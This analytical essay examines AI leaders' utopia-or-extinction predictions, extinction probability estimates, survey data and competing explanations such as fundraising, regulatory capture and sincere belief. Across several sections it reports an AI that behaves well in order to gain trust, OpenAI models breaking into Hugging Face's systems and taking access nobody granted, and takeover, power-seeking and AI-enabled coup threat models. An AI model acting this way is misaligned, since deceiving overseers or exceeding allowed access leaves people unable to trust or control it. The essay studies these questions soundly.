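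An error in predicting benchmark results may also change a forecast of AGI very little. The LEAP superforecasters put AGI 19 years after reliable eight-hour software tasks. If AI reaches that milestone two years early and nothing else in their reasoning changes, their conditional median for AGI moves only from 2047 to 2045. Nineteen years may be far too long, but the argument for a shorter gap has to rest on how AI research works, because no prediction scored so far covers that period.

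## The claim that the result will be utopia or extinction

Several company heads describe only two possible results of superintelligence, near-utopia and human extinction. The forecasting records above can't be used to test this claim, because they cover what AI can do and not its effects on the world. A forecaster who gets the date of superintelligence right can still be wrong about what follows.

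### How company leaders came to describe AI this way

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on the subject, notes that Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That June, partly joking, he told a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Six months later he helped found OpenAI. By January 2023 he was describing both extremes, saying that the good case was so good that anyone talking about it would sound crazy, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

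In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. People often cite it as an example of the two-outcome framing, but it gives no probability, doesn't mention utopia, and compares AI to pandemics, which can be severe without causing extinction.

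Musk has come closest to saying outright that the result will be either utopia or extinction. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation". The next month he told Senator Ted Cruz that the other 80% or so was the chance of extreme prosperity for all.

Amodei's numbers are similar, but they refer to something broader. In 2023 he gave a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". A lasting world dictatorship would fit both descriptions without killing everyone. He has also written an essay on the benefits of powerful AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and a later one on its dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The dangers in the second essay include mass unemployment, the use of AI to seize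 power, and AI that turns on people, all of which could happen alongside the medical advances in the first.

### What the stated probabilities mean

Many more people gave numbers in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post and describes the warnings that followed from staff at the leading companies.

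Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction are hard to compare because they use different time frames and conditions. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a similar figure from an Anthropic safety researcher, but for the next ten years. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, with no deadline. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation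 or coordinated slowdown.

The time spans make a large difference. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year. The annual risk is therefore around thirty times as high in the second estimate, although 70% is only seven times 10%. Some warnings are about a different event. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" in the very near term of irreversible loss of control, which people could survive.

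Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They are right that the difference between an estimate of 10% and one of 20% means little. But governments still have to act on some view of the risk, which could be large even if no one can put a reliable number on it.

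Asking AI models for an estimate doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a survey question to which AI researchers had given answers from 0% to 100%. Making the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Since the models are trained on what people write, including articles about that survey, their 10% estimate is probably not independent evidence.

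### The argument for only two outcomes

The argument for this framing is roughly that a superintelligence would be so capable that nobody could stop it from achieving its aims. Those aims would either be compatible with human survival or not. Whichever situation came first would last, because the superintelligence could prevent anyone from changing it. It would make people's lives extraordinarily good if it cared about them, and they would die if it didn't.

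The last step doesn't follow from the rest. Any set of aims is either compatible with human survival or not, but aims that are compatible with survival need not lead to utopia. A superintelligence that faithfully obeyed a dictator would leave most people alive but not free. The claim that there are only two outcomes also requires assuming that any AI whose aims allowed people to live would aim for them to flourish.

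Humanity might survive superintelligence without reaching utopia. Christiano and others have argued that sparing humanity would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even slight concern for people would be enough. The Earth, for instance, receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, replied that Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion but wouldn't give $77, the same fraction of his wealth, to a stranger who asked. The comparison shows that having ample resources doesn't guarantee generosity, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on human writing would have no concern for people. If Christiano is right, people might keep the Earth but have no say in anything beyond it, which few would call utopia.

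### Whether one system could get its way

The first premise requires a superintelligence to be far ahead of everything that might oppose it, including other AI. The size of its lead depends on the feedback loop in AI research. In the simple model used earlier, with a first doubling of four months, a rival four months behind starts with software half as good as the leader's. If r is 1.5, the doublings get shorter, and by the time the leader's software is about 1,000 times better than at the start, the rival's is only 32 times better. If r is 0.7, the doublings get longer, and after five of them the rival's software is less than 20% worse than the leader's. A decisive lead is therefore plausible in a fast explosion but unlikely in a slow one, unless the leader sabotages its rivals. The model leaves out theft and copying, which would help the rivals.

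Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that one system will dominate. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he imagines AI agents that represent individual people and negotiate with each other, so that power stays spread out. This would work only if the agents were loyal and roughly equal in ability, and poorer people might have to rely on weaker ones. Having several superintelligences would not make people safe either, because they could make a deal that left people out.

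Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect organisations to give AI control of important things only after it has proved reliable on less important ones, and they want many overlapping defences in case that fails. This advice is sensible for ordinary AI but less reassuring for a system that behaves well in order to be trusted, or one that takes access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

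### Whether its aims would be fatal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that extinction is the default outcome. Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by writing its goals, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Training on hard tasks favours systems that pursue goals persistently, but those goals need only lead to good performance during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence might similarly have goals that its makers never intended.

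Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials. People use both, and they could switch a superintelligence off or build a competitor, so it would have reasons to remove them even if it felt no hostility. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by studying failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first failure with a system powerful enough to overpower humanity would leave no chance to learn from it and try again.

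Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, rejected earlier versions of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't come with a wish to dominate, which humans have because their ancestors competed with each other. He also finds it absurd that an AI could be clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what people meant by an instruction.

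Neither point answers Yudkowsky and Soares. In their account, the AI seeks power because power is useful for whatever else it wants, and it understands what its makers meant but doesn't care. Pinker is more persuasive when he says that intelligence can't replace experiments. An AI that has to try things in the real world would gain power more slowly, would make mistakes, and might get caught. Engineers would have some failures to learn from.

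The main question is therefore whether the dangers of an AI system would first appear in ways that people could survive and correct. The Hugging Face incident is evidence for both sides. The models did something that nobody wanted, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but OpenAI found out and could respond. Nobody has tested whether people would notice in time if a system were far more capable than humans. Williams, who sympathises with sceptics such as Pinker, Krier and Narayanan, concedes that none of their arguments is conclusive. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a conclusive argument either. They give good reasons to expect unintended goals, but much weaker reasons to think that nearly all such goals would be fatal.

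Familiarity with these arguments varies a lot among AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 experts, who fell roughly into two camps: those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek power. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out.

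### Whether the first outcome would last

Extinction is permanent, but a good outcome might not be. People could later lose control of the AI, or a new government could misuse systems that its predecessor used well.

AI could make some situations last much longer than they used to. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died or the army refused to shoot. An AI army wouldn't refuse, and an AI system could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. But if AI can make outcomes permanent, that applies to mediocre and bad ones as much as to wonderful ones. It gives no reason to think that outcomes between utopia and extinction won't happen.

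### Outcomes that the framing leaves out

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence gradually, without any AI attacking them. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers, so both have a reason to treat people reasonably well. If AI does the work and the fighting, that reason weakens, and people lose the money and political weight they would need to reverse the change. This could happen even though each replacement might be sensible on its own.

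This scenario is hard to classify. People might live comfortably for a long time, but AI Impacts' questions about extinction also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so some of the probability that people report as extinction risk may be for futures in which nobody dies.

Power could also end up with a few people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state or company executive could use AI to seize a country, because a coup would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials. Since the AI in that case does what its owner wants, solving the technical problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares would not prevent such a coup and could make it easier.

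The result could also be a partial disaster, such as AI agents taking over the internet, which Amodei warned about in September, or an engineered disease that killed 1% of people, about 80 million. That is more than most estimates of deaths in the Second World War, but civilisation would probably recover. Governments might then regulate AI much more strictly, which could change the chance of a total disaster.

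The benefits could be large and badly distributed. Rich countries might get cures decades before poor ones, or the owners of AI might collect most of the income while other people's wages fell. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which would be an enormous change but neither utopia nor extinction.

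Bareis and colleagues think academic writing on extinction neglects outcomes like these. In the papers they reviewed, they found bold claims with little support and very little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" to describe starting with "if AI escapes control" and soon discussing the consequences as though it had. They recommend studying how people and companies are using AI now. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where much of the argument takes place, so their review doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares. But the subjects they found neglected would decide which of the intermediate futures happens.

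### How AI researchers spread their probabilities

If the two-outcome framing were common among AI researchers, their forecasts would peak at each end and dip in the middle. Several surveys have asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first in 2012 and 2013, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the results by group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the medians from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives both medians and averages from 2,704 people.

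| Respondents | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, everyone, average | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| 2012–13, people at AGI conferences, average | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| 2012–13, most-cited AI researchers, average | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| 2016, median | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2023, median | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
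| 2023, average | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |

(The medians don't add up to 100%, because each comes from a separate ranking of the answers.)

The 2023 answers have a single peak, at "on balance good". Two clear peaks appear only among people who attended conferences on AGI in 2012. They had chosen a subject that most researchers then thought eccentric, and many had probably met the two-outcome argument in that field. Their answers also raise the overall "extremely bad" figure in their survey.

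An average could hide individuals who expect only the two extreme outcomes, but not many of them. In 2023 the three middle categories together received an average of 68% of the probability. Even if everyone else had put all their probability on those categories, at most 40% of respondents could have put four fifths or more of theirs on the two extremes.

Many researchers take both extremes seriously. A 2023 survey by AI Impacts found few confident optimists or pessimists. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Unlike Musk, respondents also gave substantial probability to outcomes between the extremes.

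Someone who believes in only two outcomes could object that the question was about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a weaker condition than superintelligence. They could also object that the example given for "extremely good", rapid growth in human flourishing, is easier to achieve than utopia. Both points are fair, and a question about superintelligence might well move some probability from the middle outcomes to the extremes.

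The answers about extinction also depend on the wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the surveys have asked about it in four ways. Three gave a median of 5%, and one gave 10%. The 10% came from a question about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it should be no more likely than extinction from AI overall.

### How the middle affects the choice between speed and delay

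In November 2026 Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and how governments regulate them, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is compatible with the 25% he gave in 2025, which can be an average of the risks under good and bad choices. For example, if the risk is 2% with the right choices and 50% with the wrong ones, an average of 25% means he thinks the two are about equally likely. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the 2%, because they think no company, however careful, knows how to make superintelligence safe. They think the only right choice is not to build it yet.

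If choices can change the odds, it matters which outcomes they make more or less likely. Suppose the average answers from 2023 are the probabilities if development continues at full speed, and the five outcomes have values of 100, 50, 0, −50 and −100. Suppose also that a delay of a few years subtracts 5 points, because people have to wait for the benefits, and moves a fifth of the probability of "extremely bad" to "extremely good". All the numbers except the 2023 averages are invented for the example.

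A person who believes in only two outcomes ignores the middle three, so the remaining 23% and 9% have to be scaled up to 72% and 28%. This triples both the estimated chance of extinction and the estimated benefit of reducing it, without any new evidence.

| Outcomes considered and effect of the delay | Value of speed | Value of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes; delay cuts extinction risk by a fifth | 43.8 | 50.0 | delay |
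| Five outcomes; delay cuts extinction risk by a fifth and changes nothing else | 19.5 | 18.1 | speed |
| Five outcomes; delay also turns a fifth of "on balance bad" into "on balance good" | 19.5 | 21.7 | delay |
| Five outcomes; delay cuts extinction risk but moves 3 percentage points from "on balance good" to "on balance bad" | 19.5 | 15.1 | speed |

In the second row, extinction risk falls by 1.8 percentage points, from 9% to 7.2%. That adds 3.6 points, less than what is lost by waiting. The third row could describe a country that uses the time to prepare for unemployment and to limit what any one company or official can do with AI. In the last row, the delay lets a few companies or governments secure their lead. People who agree about extinction risk can therefore disagree about delay because they expect different things to happen in the meantime.

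The result also depends on the value assigned to extinction. In the second row, delay becomes the better choice if that value is lowered from −100 to about −178 or below. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born might put it at −10,000. The middle outcomes then hardly affect the answer, and the only important question is whether delay lowers the risk of extinction, which it might not. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, though he does want to slow down.

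Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey also favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. As the third row shows, a person could reach that view with an extinction risk of 9% if delay would also prevent some harms short of extinction.

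## Explanations of why industry leaders make these predictions

Amodei wants companies to slow AI development, but he runs one of the companies developing it fastest. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed when he called for a slowdown in September 2026, and they all continued building AI. Some people explain such behaviour by arguing that leaders talk about imminent superintelligence because it helps their companies. Others think the leaders believe what they say, though not necessarily because of the evidence.

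Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off that month's argument, tried to rule out the first kind of explanation in advance, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Many critics replied that it worked as one anyway. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applied "criti-hype", historian Lee Vinsel's term for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

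### Raising money

AI companies spend far more than an ordinary software business could justify, so their investors have to expect an enormous payoff. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, asks what else "all that capital" would be paying for. Cole Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, writes that utopia is always "just one round of investment away" in fusion energy too, a field he has long supported.

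Predictions of superintelligence can attract investors even if they think it is unlikely. Suppose a company would be worth $200 billion as a software business and $20 trillion if it built superintelligence. A 5% chance of building it raises the company's expected value to about $1.2 trillion. Investors who want a 20% annual return would also pay about nine times as much for a payoff three years away as for the same payoff 15 years away. A company that needs money therefore gains from predicting that superintelligence will arrive soon, as well as that it will be hugely valuable.

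Companies can attract investment without mentioning extinction, and the risk of extinction makes the investment worse because shareholders would not survive to collect returns. Critics who say these warnings are meant to attract investment therefore also have to argue that investors take danger as proof of power. Paris Marx (2026) makes this claim in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, saying that stories about rogue AI generate press and impress potential investors.

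In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the heads of the biggest technology companies had said about the dangers of AI, to test whether they were spreading fear because it served their interests. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, his article in Obsolete, reports that most of them dismissed the fear. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought it "more hysterical" than valid. Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence.

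This is good evidence against an industry-wide plan but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Meta could pay for AI out of their profits, while the start-ups had to persuade outsiders to fund them. Lovely points out that the start-ups' leaders had also become more cheerful as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said of AI's future, "I think it's going to be great," and his main essay of 2024 didn't mention extinction.

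The warnings grew louder again in 2026, when both companies were considering selling shares to the public. That timing fits the fundraising explanation, but the warnings also followed the Hugging Face break-in and a year of very fast progress, so it fits sincere alarm equally well.

### Advertising a product as fearsome

A related explanation is that warnings about AI's power help sell it to customers. "If AI can wipe out civilization," Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". The journalist Brian Merchant made this argument in 2023, and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him saying that scaring off customers doesn't matter "when what you're selling is the fearsome power". The same article recalls Joseph Bernstein's argument that people who claimed disinformation on Facebook had decided elections were unintentionally telling advertisers that Facebook could persuade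 anyone of anything.

Announcing that a product is too powerful to release makes it seem scarce as well as powerful. Critics accused OpenAI of this tactic in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, saying that people might misuse it. But withholding a product delays sales, so the tactic makes sense only if the publicity is worth more than the lost revenue.

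In *Dear AI Companies*, written in June 2026 after Anthropic's report on self-improving AI, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers existed. Newport means to show that AI companies are hypocritical, but his comparison also shows why danger usually makes a poor advertisement. The critics would answer that an AI that breaks into other companies' computers must be good at hacking, whereas a burning truck isn't a sign of a strong engine.

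That answer explains some warnings better than others. A business might want an AI that can find flaws in any software, but not one that ignores instructions. If companies chose their warnings for their advertising value, they would probably talk mostly about how much harm a criminal could do with their models, and much less about losing control of the models themselves. But Coxon and Amodei have warned about loss of control, the kind of failure a customer would least want in a product.

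The companies' paid advertisements do not rely on fear either. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with AI organising book clubs and helping with eulogies. He thinks the commercials make AI seem acceptable while the warnings make it seem powerful. This explanation could be true, but it is hard to test because it fits both frightening and reassuring messages.

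### Shaping regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its leading firms shape rules to their own advantage. Critics on the right and the left both accuse AI companies of it, but they mean nearly opposite things.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his view, fear leads states to pass burdensome laws, which hurt start-ups more than large companies. A law that costs $65 million a year to comply with would take about 0.1% of what Anthropic was earning by September 2026, but more than the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long made a similar charge, and Obsolete notes that Ted Cruz and JD Vance have taken it up.

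Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, having companies in democracies commit to common rules, and coordinating with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) considers these potentially good ideas but worries that the rules will be too weak. He objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the industry would largely be regulating itself.

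Karpf is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose large fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic, does the same work as its staff and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would be more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts the auditor approved before both collapsed. The job offer that a member of METR's team turned down shows the risk is real.

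Evidence for one of these accusations can count against the other. If Anthropic supports an expensive law with strong penalties, Sacks looks more likely to be right and Karpf less so. If it supports voluntary commitments and resists legal liability, the reverse is true.

There are also innocent explanations for what each of them describes. Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so they would exempt small start-ups, though not a rival large enough to catch up with Anthropic. A company that sincerely thought a safety practice important would adopt it first and then want the law to require it of everyone, so Anthropic's proposals would also match its existing practices if it were sincere.

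### Drawing attention away from present harms

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a piece for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies have found a new way to respond to concerns about the harm their products do now, which is to talk about much greater harm the products might do later. When the heads of American cigarette companies met in December 1953 to discuss the evidence that smoking was dangerous, they decided to cast doubt on it by calling for more research. Even the nuclear industry, he says, always played down the risk of a catastrophe.

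According to Kayser-Bril, politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The industry's open letters then made those problems look small. He notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but that in September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction statement that the company heads had signed. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw that the story worked and kept telling it than that they met to plan this.

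In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan describes what he thinks people overlook as a result. Algorithms direct the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers and monitor their breaks, and poorly paid moderators look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, adds copyright theft, and Marx thinks environmental damage is the greater threat.

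These harms deserve attention whatever the companies' motives are. But the history shows only that officials began talking about extinction, which doesn't mean they stopped caring about other harms. ChatGPT was also released between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, which would have changed almost anyone's list of risks. O'Sullivan acknowledges that the American executive order of 2023 covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, and that the AI Act regulates present harms. His complaint that the American order's strongest obligations concerned the largest models is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that officials have abandoned present harms.

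AlgorithmWatch's own position is milder than the one in Kayser-Bril's article. The organization's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention AGI and superintelligence receive while existing models already need governing.

If the companies meant to distract people from the effects of AI they can already see, the plan has gone badly, because frightened people seem to have become angrier about those effects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI labs in September as "in full panic" because the public disliked AI and despised data centres, even before the latest warnings.

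### Recruiting staff and justifying the race

Talk of saving humanity can help a company hire people and keep them working hard. O'Sullivan thinks it also provides moral cover, because routine complaints look trivial beside the work of preventing extinction. He points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and employees threatened to leave unless he returned. O'Sullivan concludes that profit mattered more than the company's mission to benefit humanity. The employees could also have thought that Altman was the best person to carry out that mission.

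Believing that superintelligence is dangerous can justify building it. Seymour writes in Jacobin that "the risk is the justification": if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google, which had bought DeepMind. Each company can say the same about its rivals, and O'Sullivan complains that "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness".

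This reasoning can make sense. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if it leaves AI to its rivals and 20% if it takes part. By its own estimate, taking part reduces the risk, though a 20% chance of catastrophe remains. But if its arrival makes the rivals hurry and raises the risk to 28%, it has done harm. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the people who estimate them own shares in the company.

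O'Sullivan also argues that leaders use the danger to present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", whom everyone else must trust with money and power. Kayser-Bril agrees that leaders want people to think only the makers of AI can control it. But the danger of AI is no reason to believe that only its makers can control it. If AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that seems to be an argument for taking it out of private hands.

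A drawback of this recruiting strategy is that it attracts people who take the danger seriously, and some of them will resign and tell the public that their employer is reckless. Coxon did so, and his thread had 142 million views on X within about two days, according to Axios.

### Sincere belief

The simplest explanation is that the leaders have looked at the evidence and believe what they say. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. An employee at a leading company told Lovely much the same after private discussions with "basically everyone relevant".

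The fear is also older than the companies. I. J. Good raised the problem of control in 1965, and Altman gave his first warning before OpenAI existed. This history is a problem for Philip Ball's claim, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that extinction is a story the AI industry itself has imposed. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canada's parliament that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because these concerns go back decades, though he accepted that company heads might sometimes exaggerate (openparliament.ca).

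Newport thinks the companies' behaviour would be no better if they were sincere. He argues that if they believe their products could destroy the economy or the species, they have a duty to stop immediately and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people for money. The charge is serious, but it doesn't show that the leaders are insincere. A reader of Newport's blog pointed out that fossil-fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and carried on. Unlike AI companies, which announce the danger, fossil-fuel companies hid it, but their example shows that people can believe their product is harmful and still sell it.

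Newport later gave more weight to sincere belief as an explanation. In September he wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which says that talking to sources connected to the companies persuaded him that "futurist ideas" drive much of their irresponsible behaviour, more than the wish for a successful share sale does. He still thinks OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence, but he thinks the danger is that they believe they can and so run reckless experiments.

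### Why sincere people might still be wrong

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found and join AI companies, so this view can be more common at those companies than among researchers in general, even if nobody lies or changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 equally able researchers, 100 expect AGI within five years. If 20 of those 100 join an AI company and 9 of the other 900 do, then 20 of the company's 29 researchers (69%) expect AGI within five years, compared with 10% of the whole group.

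Investors add a second selection effect. If the founders with the boldest forecasts raise the most money, the heads of the largest companies will tend to have unusually bold forecasts. They will sincerely believe these forecasts, which help their companies even though nobody adopted them for that reason.

Many of the early believers came from the same circles. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport argues that when AI suddenly improved, the rationalists, an online community that had spent years discussing rogue AI, thought events had proved them right and saw themselves as "potential saviors of humanity". O'Sullivan stresses that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, paid for AI safety research, and that members of the movement took jobs in AI companies and governments.

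Selection explains agreement among people inside the companies better than it explains why outsiders have come to agree with them. Dwarkesh Patel, for example, changed his forecast in November after watching AI's progress in mathematics. But enthusiasm can also spread among outsiders through repetition. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, uses the idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves.

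Motivated reasoning is a different source of error, in which self-interest affects how people weigh the evidence for what they sincerely believe. Matt O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, suggests that AI developers may let their own marketing influence how they see their technology. Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. His claim is probably too strong, because insiders see new models months before anyone else, and company leaders have recently forecast AI's abilities better than most outsiders.

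Self-interest would affect some of a leader's beliefs more than others. It is uncomfortable to believe that one's work might kill everyone, so wishful thinking alone should make leaders less likely to believe it. It is more comfortable to believe that AI is about to be immensely valuable, that it will arrive whatever any one company does, and that it is safest in one's own hands, so these beliefs deserve the most suspicion. Karpf sees something like this in Amodei, whose concern he considers genuine but weaker than his commercial ambition: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

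### What scholars mean by hype

Researchers who study hype usually treat it as something that spreads between people, not as one person's false statement. Devon Powers, a communication scholar, defined it in 2012 as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion" that ends in a crisis over the value of what is promoted.

Jascha Bareis's *Ask Me Anything* (2026) applies this approach to chatbots. Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. He concludes that company heads, journalists, politicians and readers all helped to spread the excitement. The newspaper used the language of battle more than the executives did. Google's head, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him.

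Bareis also offers an explanation that falls between lying and sincere belief. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. This would explain why a leader might talk about extinction one year and boundless prosperity the next without seeming to notice the change.

But his evidence can't establish indifference to the truth, because that is a state of mind and public statements show only how people argue. His definition of hype also includes the words "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible", so calling a prediction hype in this sense assumes that it is implausible. His list of prominent figures includes Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who don't run AI companies and have warned about the technology as strongly as anyone.

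The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the broadest version of the case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" itself as a marketing term, and they think that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both wrongly assume that the technology is enormously powerful. They would rather discuss particular systems and the people those systems affect, which is useful when a company makes vague claims. But their argument depends on AI being much weaker than its makers say, and that is harder to maintain than it was in 2025, now that AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that critics on the left have largely refused to engage with AI seriously and so have ceded the debate to the right. It quotes an OpenAI employee in support, who is not a neutral source, but the concern doesn't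 depend on him.

### Where the explanations conflict

Several of these explanations can be true together, but they don't all lead one to expect the same things.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | bolder claims before funding rounds and share sales | the same claims when the company needs no money |
| Fearsome advertising | warnings that stress how capable the product is | warnings about defects that put customers off |
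| Capture through heavy rules | support for costly laws that small rivals can't afford | support for laws that burden only the largest companies |
| Capture through weak rules | praise for regulation, resistance to liability and fines | support for an outside body with power to stop a model |
| Distraction | talk of extinction when lawmakers turn to present harms | support for strong rules on present harms |
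| Recruiting and racing | appeals to the mission, constant mention of worse rivals | slowing down when rivals do not |
| Sincere belief from evidence | equal or greater fear in private; views that change with the evidence | private indifference |
| Selection | views that predate the company and differ from outsiders' | staff who had ordinary views when they joined |
| Motivated reasoning | sincere views that shift as the speaker's interests shift | lasting beliefs that cost the speaker a lot |

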